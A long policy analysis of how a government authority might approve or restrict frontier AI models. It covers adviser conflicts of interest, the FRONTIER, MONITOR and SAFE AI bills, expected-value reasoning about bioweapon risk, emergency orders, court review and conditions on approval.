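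People in AI policy change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers, five of whom had changed jobs by the time it came out. One went to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, two to a grantmaking organization, and one to a California state agency. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report, but they show how hard it would be to find experienced advisers who could never work for a company they assess.

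Dependence on access can influence even an adviser who takes no money. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5. An evaluator in that position knows that a harsh report could mean less access next time. No study has measured how much this changes evaluators' reports, and an experiment would be difficult because companies decide who gets access and rarely explain why. A legal right to the evidence, which the commissioner already needs for other reasons, would remove most of this pressure.

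A shared outlook is harder to deal with because it can bias advice without anyone exerting influence. In AI it could make advice too alarmed as well as too lenient, since many specialists in catastrophic risk have ties to the effective altruism movement, and many engineers believe in the product they helped to build. Every adviser has some outlook, but the commissioner can include people from other fields, such as her microbiologist, who has no obligations to anyone in AI.

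### Governments that replace or supervise their advisers

Politicians can influence advice by replacing the advisers instead of telling them what to write. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines people should get and when. On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee had been plagued by conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp. He also complained that the previous administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024, and that without dismissals the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

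Kennedy's complaint about conflicts was out of date. A 2025 study of the vaccine committee found that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Genevieve Kanter, who led the study, had also published the 2014 study of drug committees, under the name Pham-Kanter.

Two days after the dismissals, Kennedy named eight new members. Several had publicly criticized vaccines, and two had been paid experts in lawsuits against a vaccine maker. Later that month the new committee advised against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, although repeated studies had found no evidence that it harms people at the dose used in vaccines. In December 2025 the committee voted 8 to 3 to end the recommendation, in place since 1991, that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine. If the mother had tested negative for the virus,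 parents and doctors would decide whether to vaccinate. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend the vaccine for all newborns.

The new members may have believed their own advice, but Kennedy could predict much of it from what they had already said, so choosing them had much the same effect as dictating it. The old members had staggered terms, which are meant to stop one administration from replacing a whole committee at once, but the secretary could end those terms whenever he liked. A government needs some way to repair a committee that industry has captured. Kennedy could have removed individual members for conflicts of interest he could document, and the public could then have checked his reasons.

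CAISSI, the US government's AI testing center, has no such committee. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy there, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

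CAISI had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics told the AP they feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making decisions. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, but said that President Trump had asked his science council for a report on AI's risks and would ensure continued American leadership "for the benefit of the American people". Some people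 outside the government thought the move might bring the center more attention and money.

The White House has a reasonable point, because advisers are useless if nobody consults them, and it is still unclear whether anyone asked CAISSI about Fable 5 before Lutnick restricted it. The critics were describing what might happen. But the people who now supervise the testers also want American AI companies to stay ahead, and outsiders can't tell whether that affects CAISSI's findings as long as it publishes nothing. Letting CAISSI publish again would answer most of the criticism, and the government could do that while keeping it close to the White House.

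Secrecy can also help the largest companies influence the standards that advisers apply. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration showed its unpublished framework for reviewing models to selected technology companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

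### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be hired

Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and hire its own independent verification organization (IVO) from those the government had licensed. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft gave the power to license IVOs to the director of CAISI, a post that has since become vacant. The July bill gives that power to a new under secretary, whom the commerce secretary would appoint.

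The bill tries to offset the developer's influence. To get a license, an IVO would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. It would also have to report where its money comes from and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if a later change compromised that independence. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The government could order another assessment to check the findings. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are.

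These are useful protections, and sending reports to both sides at once would prevent the problem METR had with OpenAI. But the yearly review would cover the whole market for verifiers, and the audit office could only recommend changes. The July text from the US House of Representatives forbids developers to tie an assessor's pay to the result, but only for a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans. For IVOs, it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations.

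The main weakness is that IVOs would have very few clients, because only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire one. If six companies qualified and an IVO worked for two of them, losing either could cost it half its income. Such an organization would be hard to call independent of the industry, whatever its staff had disclosed.

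Fathom argues that verifiers would stay honest because they would compete and could lose their licenses. Competition has sometimes had the opposite effect. Banks that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated the bonds, and could switch to whichever agency gave the highest ratings. One agency, Moody's, later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The threat of losing a license would also be weaker than it sounds, because a careless AI verifier might go years without a catastrophe. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Few organizations would dare to do the work without some protection, but this protection removes another reason to be careful.

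### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good evidence exists on the problems that arise when companies hire their own inspectors, and on how to fix them. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have their pollution audited every year by auditors the factories chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years.

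The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system and left the rest in the old one. 3ie's *Truth telling third party audits and response* lists the changes. Each factory in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent agencies revisited some factories, without choosing them in advance, and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

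Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent actually did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The factories then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

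This is stronger evidence than any of the studies of drug committees, because the researchers assigned factories at random and could check each report against a second measurement. But they made all the changes together, so the main comparison can't show how much each one helped. For example, central payment may do little unless someone repeats the readings.

An AI authority could copy most of the system. A second team can repeat a sample of laboratory tests or attacks on a safeguard, although nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, as a probe measures emissions in a chimney. Random assignment would be weaker with only three or four qualified assessors, since a developer would soon know them all. Central payment would still work, because large developers would already pay the government a registration fee under the FRONTIER Act, and the same office could collect fees for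 the assessments and pay the assessors.

### Whether to exclude people with industry ties

The strongest objection to excluding every adviser who has ever worked for an AI company or taken its money is that a commissioner would lose most of the people who understand the systems. *Trust but Verify* accepts that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for drawing on the industry's specialists, who have more capacity than the government. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also preferred competing private assessors, partly because he thought a central regulator would adapt too slowly.

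Excluding advisers with conflicts of interest has done damage in medicine too. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting about whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart. No cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. But they also found that on 7 of the 16 drug committees, members disclosed ties in 20 percent or fewer of their appearances, and argued that with enough effort an agency could find advisers largely free of such ties. Finding them is probably easier in medicine, where universities and hospitals employ thousands of specialists, than in the field of breaking AI safeguards.

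Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the commissioner could bar people whose current ties are only to the applicant from estimating the risk, instead of excluding everyone or nobody. They could still explain how the system works and answer the panel's questions, because the panel can check an explanation more easily than a probability. The third adviser, who used to work for the developer, could show her colleagues where the safeguards are likely to fail and leave the estimate to them. If she still owned the developer's shares, she would have to sell them first.

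### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the cheapest and most common remedy, but it may be the least effective on its own. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average, while those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if the guesser knew how they were paid. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. After the FDA required more detailed disclosure in January 2002, its advisory committee members revealed much more about their ties, but the share who had ties or stepped aside hardly changed.

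| Remedy | Best evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The coin experiment and the FDA's 2002 rule | Fairly strong evidence that it does little alone. The authority still needs it to apply the other remedies. |
| Exclusion | Lurie and colleagues; Pham-Kanter | Moderate. Removing advisers with ties would change some votes but few outcomes. |
| Random assignment | Duflo and colleagues | Strong for the whole package in Gujarat, but nobody has tested it for AI. |
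| Central payment | Duflo and colleagues | The same as for random assignment, and easier to use when there are few assessors. |
| Fixed terms | The vaccine committee | Weak, because it rests on single cases. Terms fail if a minister can end them early. |
| Dismissal only for cause | The vaccine committee | Weak, but it would have blocked the move that Kennedy made. |
| Publication | CAISSI's silence since the summer | Weak. It lets outsiders find errors, but only if someone looks for them. |

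The weak evidence for the last three remedies is not a reason to reject them, because researchers can't randomly assign ministers to dismiss their advisers, and the measures cost little. They also protect against capture by governments. Central payment can't do that and might increase the risk, since a minister who controls the fund can threaten to cut it. The commissioner's statute could finance the fund from fees that the legislature sets for several years at a time, give her advisers single four-year terms, and require a published reason for any dismissal. In the United States, the dismissal rule might not hold up in court for every official, because the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from removal.

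She should also test her assessors for capture directly by mixing models with known dangers into the real applications, which would reveal a large change. Suppose she used ten dangerous models and treated fewer than seven catches as a failure. The captured panel would fail about 99 percent of the time, and the original panel about 12 percent.

But an assessor may favor a developer only when she believes the model is theirs. To detect this, the commissioner could borrow Murrie's design and give two assessors the same test records, telling one that they come from the applicant and the other that they come from a competitor. The commissioner would have to tell assessors in advance that some files carry false names, or they would stop trusting her when they found out. One pair of scores would prove little, because honest assessors also disagree. If records labeled with the applicant's name repeatedly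 scored better over several years, the commissioner would know that the scores were biased, even if each adviser was sure that the bias was not their own.

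## How the authority decides, gives reasons and is reviewed

The commissioner's advisers have given her probabilities and numbers of patients, but it is her job to decide how many treated patients would justify a small chance of a massacre. She has to put that judgment in writing and be ready to defend it before a judge who understands the model no better than she does.

### From an estimate to a decision

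Suppose she values one year of the full release at $1 billion, mostly because of the patients it would help. She puts the cost of an attack at $100 billion, which is 10,000 deaths at $10 million each. If *p* is the chance of an attack in that year, the release is worth 1 − 100*p* billion dollars on average, and refusal is worth zero. Release is better only if *p* is below 1 percent. She could have arrived at her announced limit this way.

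Before the laboratory test, her advisers' working estimates had a median of 0.5 percent and a mean of 1.56 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gave 0.64 percent. Given these stakes, the median supports release and the mean supports refusal.

Her third option is to approve the release with a stricter filter on biology questions. Suppose the filter would cost $0.2 billion in lost benefits and halve the risk. Release with the filter is then worth 0.8 − 50*p* billion dollars, which is better than release without it if *p* is above 0.4 percent and better than refusal if *p* is below 1.6 percent. All three pooled estimates fall in that range.

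| Average value, in $ million | Median (0.5%) | Geometric mean of odds (0.64%) | Mean (1.56%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 500 | 360 | −560 |
| Release with the filter | 550 | 480 | 20 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the filter available, she no longer has to know which pooling rule is right. But the mean is the rule that fits a calculation of average costs, and under the mean the filter is better than refusal by only $20 million. If the filter cut the risk by 48 percent instead of 50, refusal would be slightly better. She should have someone measure the filter's effect before relying on it.

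The laboratory test then raised the estimates. Allowing for the chance that their analysis is flawed, the advisers now put the risk at 3.1 percent for a full release and 0.4 percent if only verified researchers can use the biology features. The restricted version would help about 14,000 patients in the first year instead of 20,000. At the same $50,000 per patient, its benefits are worth $0.7 billion. On average, the full release loses $2.1 billion and the restricted one gains $0.3 billion.

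Two of the advisers' numbers could reverse that result. The restricted release is worth its risk only if it helps at least 8,000 patients, but the sixth adviser's range starts at 3,500. It is also not worth the risk if the chance of a serious flaw in the analysis is above about 10 percent, because the total risk would then exceed 0.7 percent. That total would still be within her 1 percent limit, but she set that limit with the benefits of a full release in mind.

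The $100 billion average cost of an attack is the least reliable number in the calculation. The advisers estimated the chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, with no upper limit. If one such attack in 50 became a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the average cost would triple to about $300 billion, and the restricted release would lose about $0.5 billion. So she has to ask her advisers how large an attack might be, which she had not asked before. If they reply that the steps in the test concern an agent that does not spread between people, and that a pandemic is far less likely than 1 in 50, the restricted release remains the best choice.

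Other objections apply regardless of how large the numbers are. Multiplying a harm by its probability treats a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to 100 certain deaths. Many people think a society should do more to avoid the first, because 10,000 deaths at once can do damage that scattered deaths do not. The calculation also weighs one person's cure against another person's death, whether or not the second person agreed to the exchange.

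These are good reasons not to decide by arithmetic alone. But a commissioner who declines to put a price on lives still implies one whenever she signs an approval or a refusal. If she writes down her prices, a critic can substitute different ones and see whether the decision changes.

### How often a regulator follows its advisers

The best record of what authorities do with expert advice comes from the FDA. Audrey Zhang and colleagues reported in 2019 that the agency had departed from about 22 percent of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than the committee.

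A 2023 study by C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues covered only drugs, from 2010 to 2021. The agency's actions matched 88 percent of the votes. In votes on a first approval, the agency approved the drug after 97 percent of favorable votes but withheld approval after only 67 percent of unfavorable ones. It was therefore much more likely to overrule an unfavorable vote than a favorable one.

The two studies point in opposite directions partly because they counted different things. Zhang's team included medical devices and other kinds of decision. Daval's team recorded each drug's status as of late 2022, so a drug that was approved on better evidence years after a negative vote counts as a disagreement. Some of the overruled warnings may therefore have been correct at the time.

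An agency can also avoid disagreeing with its advisers by not consulting them. The FDA's drug advisory committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug center, said the agency wanted to move away from having committees vote on individual drugs.

The FDA is an expert authority, since it employs thousands of scientists who can read the same data as its advisory committee. The AI commissioner has no such staff. If she thinks her advisers have misjudged how much the model helps in a laboratory, she is probably wrong, and she should ask for a second analysis instead of substituting her own. But she can accept their findings and still tolerate more or less risk than they would, because that decision is her job under the statute.

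### The aducanumab approval

The FDA's best-known recent override concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because the drug seemed to be failing. When more data came in, one trial showed a small benefit at the high dose and the other showed none.

In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 advisers whether the successful trial, on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether it could reasonably treat that trial as its main evidence. None said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain.

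The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on a different ground. Its *accelerated approval* rules let it accept a drug's effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab cleared deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain, and the FDA decided that this met the standard. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute measure.

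Three of the advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, who also co-wrote the 2023 study of committee votes, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

The FDA's decision was defensible: it published its reasons, patients had few other treatments, and later trials of two similar drugs found that patients whose amyloid cleared declined a little more slowly. But no committee had tested the deciding argument, because the agency adopted it after the vote. If the commissioner wants to approve or refuse the model for a reason her advisers never examined, she should ask them to examine it before she signs.

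### Having to explain a departure

An authority with a duty to explain can still reject advice, but it is much harder to do so quietly. Sweden has applied this idea to legislation for over a century. Its Lagrådet, or Council on Legislation, consists of current and former judges of the two highest courts. The government is supposed to send the council important bills before they go to parliament, and has to tell parliament why if it doesn't. The judges examine whether a bill fits the constitution and other laws, and whether it is likely to achieve its stated purpose. They publish their opinion, which is not binding.

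In 2018 the Swedish government proposed letting thousands of young asylum seekers stay in the country to finish school. The council wrote that the bill had reached the limit of acceptable drafting. The government went ahead, and parliament passed the law that June. A migration court in Malmö refused to apply it, but in September the migration court of appeal ruled that courts could apply it. Because of the council's opinion, parliament had the criticism in front of it when it voted. The opinion didn't stop the law, and perhaps it shouldn't have, since voters had elected the people who wanted it.

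American air pollution law goes further by letting a court judge the explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency must explain any important difference between a standard it proposes and its scientific committee's recommendations. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine soot at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that the agency had not adequately explained why 15 was safe enough, and told it to reconsider. The agency lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

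If officials must give reasons only when they reject the experts' advice, an official can follow it by signing one line, but one who rejects it must write 20 pages and expect a lawsuit. Many would follow the advice to save trouble, and the experts would end up deciding. The commissioner's statute should require reasons whether the official follows the advice or rejects it.

Her reasons in this case could be short:

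> I accept the advisers' findings, including their answer to the dissent. I refuse the full release because its estimated risk of 3.1 percent is above the limit I published in advance. I approve a release that limits the biology features to verified researchers. Its estimated risk is 0.4 percent, and I judge that its benefit to about 14,000 patients justifies that risk. I would have refused it if I had expected it to help fewer than 8,000 patients.

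A biologist who reads this can dispute the 0.4 percent, and a patients' group can dispute the 8,000, without guessing what the commissioner thought.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three main bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in who has to act before a model is released.

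LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee. That version leaves the decision to release with the developer and lets the government step in only in an emergency. It would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports. Representative Trahan's later revision still relies on IVOs but no longer overrides stronger state laws. Representative Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revision.

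Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it depends on IVOs for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors' outline also provides for civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, argues in the same document that AI companies "ought to be able to show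 they've done their homework".

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | The government, before release | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the secretary does not block it |
| Who advises | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who has to make the case | The secretary, for an order | In effect the developer, which needs approval | The developer for the standards, and the secretary for a block |
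| What happens if officials do nothing | The release goes ahead | The model stays unreleased, unless the law sets another default | For the first 18 months, the release goes ahead |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Before the laboratory test, three of the commissioner's advisers put the risk below 1 percent and two put it above. Under a licensing law, the developer would have had to prove that the risk was below the limit and would probably have failed, which would have kept the model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would have gone on sale, because an official would have had to prove that the risk was above the limit and would probably have failed too.

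Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because it has most of the evidence and can pay for more. But a cautious regulator could then always ask for one more test. A published limit protects against that because the developer knows what it has to show.

The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem. A new regulator needs time to write standards and hire evaluators, but it could start with a short list of required tests and add to it.

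### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The July text from the US House of Representatives describes in detail how a government could stop a model. Trahan's revision keeps a power to block dangerous models, but its time limits may differ from those in the July text.

| Step | Time limit in the July text |
|---|---|
| An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk refers it to the commerce secretary | 72 hours after it reaches that conclusion |
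| The secretary issues a *provisional order* suspending or restricting the model | Takes effect when the developer receives it |
| The developer applies for a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the order |
| The secretary holds the hearing and decides | Within 30 days of the application |
| The provisional order lapses | After 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| The secretary issues a *final order* | Only while the provisional order is in force |
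| The final order lapses | After 90 days, unless the secretary renews it for up to 90 more |
| The developer asks the secretary to lift an order | The secretary answers within 14 days |
| The developer challenges a final order in the federal trial court in Washington | The judge sets a schedule within 10 days of the filing |

The secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order. He must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too immediate to do so. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, he must also apply them and attach the result. Every order must state the conditions for ending it. He must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed, and each renewal needs a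 new finding based on the facts at that time.

The bill would have required far more than Anthropic got in Lutnick's letter about Fable 5. The secretary would have had to tell the company what act or circumstance created the danger and what correction, if any, would remove it. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

The procedure still gives the secretary a great deal of control. He has to consult the new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. That line also lets the secretary appoint the under secretary, so his main adviser would owe her job to him. The secretary also decides the hearing on his own order, or picks the officer who conducts it. He bears the burden of showing "adequate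 evidence", but the bill does not define that phrase.

Except for constitutional claims, no judge may review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. If he lets the provisional order lapse instead, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was justified. The Fable controls lasted only 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without any judge looking at the evidence.

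A short period without court review is defensible when the danger is real and imminent, because the harm might occur while a judge paused the order for a week to read the papers. But the developer should be able to challenge a provisional order afterward, even if it has lapsed, because a secretary who expected that challenge would take more care when issuing the order.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter reportedly referred to foreign military intelligence. A later secretary could cite a similar reason and claim that the emergency procedure did not apply.

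### When the evaluator misses the deadline

An approval process needs a rule, set in advance, for reviews that aren't finished on time. OpenAI has proposed a system in which the release may go ahead if the review misses its deadline. This protects developers from a regulator that never answers and gives the evaluator a strong reason to finish.

The panel in the earlier example reviews 1,000 models, of which 50 are unsafe, and catches 80 percent of the unsafe ones. Suppose it runs out of time on one application in five, at random. If unreviewed models go ahead, 8 unsafe models that the panel would have caught are released. If unreviewed models wait, 171 safe models that the panel would have cleared are delayed. So waiting is the better default if releasing an unsafe model is more than about 21 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That is almost certainly true for a model that might help someone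 make a biological weapon.

In practice, the comparison is less favorable to OpenAI's rule. Evaluators take longest over the models that are hardest to understand, so those reviews would be the most likely to run late. A developer could also slow the review by handing over records late, unless the review period starts only when the evidence is complete.

Deadlines can affect the quality of a review even when reviewers meet them. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data. The researchers corrected some errors but stood by their conclusion.

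The evaluator's budget then determines how much protection the law gives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed check before release would bind developers only as far as the government's testing center had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

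Anthropic has proposed letting the government block a release. This goes further than OpenAI's rule, because officials could act on a danger whether or not a review had finished. But officials would have to choose to use this power, and those who are short of staff or afraid of a lawsuit may not. Both companies would be applicants under their own proposals, and OpenAI's default is the one that favors the applicant.

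An authority can also abuse a default of refusal by never replying, which rejects the application without giving reasons and leaves a court little to examine. The commissioner's statute could allow her one 30-day extension if she publishes an explanation. If she misses that deadline as well, the developer could offer the model to the verified researchers but not to the public, and ask a court to order a decision.

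### What a court can check

A judge who reviews the commissioner's decision must also assess technical claims without being an expert, but with less time and no advisers. American courts have dealt with this by deferring to agencies on most technical predictions and examining how the agencies reasoned.

The Supreme Court set out both halves of this approach within 18 days in June 1983. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, nuclear regulators had told their licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release no radiation into the environment. Opponents argued that nobody could know this. The court upheld the assumption, partly because the regulators had considered the uncertainty openly. It held that when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

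*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* concerned a rule requiring new cars to protect passengers automatically, with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. Carmakers planned to put the belts in about 99 percent of cars. In 1981 the agency responsible dropped the whole rule because people could easily detach the belts. The court overturned that decision because the agency had never explained why it rejected requiring airbags, which was the obvious alternative if the belts were useless.

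A judge would probably apply the first case to the advisers' 3.1 percent figure, provided the advisers had explained how they reached it and what they were unsure of. The second case would matter if the commissioner had refused the application outright. Her advisers' report included the option of a restricted release, and refusing without considering it would repeat the agency's mistake with airbags.

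When judges defer to an agency's predictions, the agency has a reason to present its policy choices as scientific findings. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this the "science charade" in 1995. An official who writes "the model is unsafe" may get more deference than one who writes "the risk is 3.1 percent, and I won't accept more than 1 percent", although the second statement is more honest and easier to correct. Judges could counter this by deferring only when an agency has stated its estimate of the risk separately from the limit it will accept.

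In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling did not end their deference to an agency's factual findings. A year later, the court cited *Baltimore Gas* again when it told judges not to second-guess an environmental study of a Utah railroad.

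The distinction could decide a case under the FRONTIER Act, which defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A developer might argue that an attack must be close at hand. The secretary might reply that a model on sale with a 3 percent chance each year of enabling a massacre is a present risk. The dispute is about what the words mean, so a judge would decide it without deferring to the secretary. The ruling would determine whether the emergency power covers most dangerous models or hardly any.

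Judge Lin's March 2026 injunction for Anthropic against the Defense Department involved even less science, because she did not have to decide how reliable Claude would be in a weapon. She found it likely that the department had labeled the company a supply chain risk to punish it for publicly criticizing the government's position in their contract dispute. Courts are good at deciding whether an agency acted to punish someone. An authority that had a weak technical case but followed proper procedure would have been much harder to challenge.

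Courts have limited power to review some decisions. The export control law that Lutnick used in June exempts the department's actions from the usual rules on judicial review, although a company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution. Failures to act are also hard to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally not review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. A developer can therefore sue over an order that stops its model, but people whom the model endangers will usually find it much harder to sue if the agency doesn't issue one. This gives an official who wants to avoid court a reason to leave dangerous models alone. Requiring a written decision on every application, as the commissioner's statute does, weakens that reason because the official must then defend approvals too.

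### Conditions, expiry and renewal

The commissioner has approved the restricted release, and its risk now depends on whether the developer keeps the biology features away from people who aren't approved to use them. She can specify a test for the identity checks as a condition of the release. Requiring only that the checks remain "effective" would be useless, because the two sides would argue about what the word means. Before the decision, her advisers tried 40 false identities, and 2 got past the checks. They will try 40 new ones each month.

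If the true failure rate is still 5 percent, five or more will get through in only about 5 percent of months, compared with about 92 percent if the rate has risen to 20 percent, so five is a reasonable trigger. But even if the checks have not changed, she has about a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm in six months. The first alarm should therefore lead to a second test within days, and the developer should have to suspend the biology features only if that test fails too.

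She should publish the conditions, except for details that would help an attacker. If she doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the developer is meeting them, as with Anthropic's undisclosed commitments on Fable 5.

Conditions that an applicant can meet after approval are much weaker than those it must meet beforehand. The FDA approved aducanumab on condition that Biogen run another trial to confirm that the drug helped patients, with results due by 2030, but Biogen abandoned the drug before then. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. The trial meant to confirm its benefit failed in 2019, but the manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, six months after the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to remove it.

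Makena's approval had no end date, so the FDA had to build a case for withdrawing it. When an approval expires, the company has to make the case for renewing it. The commissioner's approval expires when her advisers' report does, after six months at the latest, and the developer has to apply again to continue.

Renewals can become a formality. Judges renewed the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page three times without learning that the first application was wrong. So the developer should have to submit new evidence for each renewal, and at least one adviser who did not work on the first report should review that evidence. Six months without an attack would be very weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of six months without an attack would be 99.8 percent if the yearly risk were 0.4 percent, and still about 97 percent if it were 6 percent.

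Evidence about the benefits will be much better by then. The commissioner approved the release because she expected it to help about 14,000 patients a year, and she judged that it had to help at least 8,000 to justify its risk. If hospitals report that it has helped fewer than 4,000 in the first six months, the release isn't worth its risk by her own standard, even if the identity checks have worked perfectly.

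By then, hospitals may depend on the model, which would make it hard for her to let the approval lapse. She can reduce that pressure by requiring the developer to reapply two months before the end date and by advising hospitals from the start to keep another way of doing the work.
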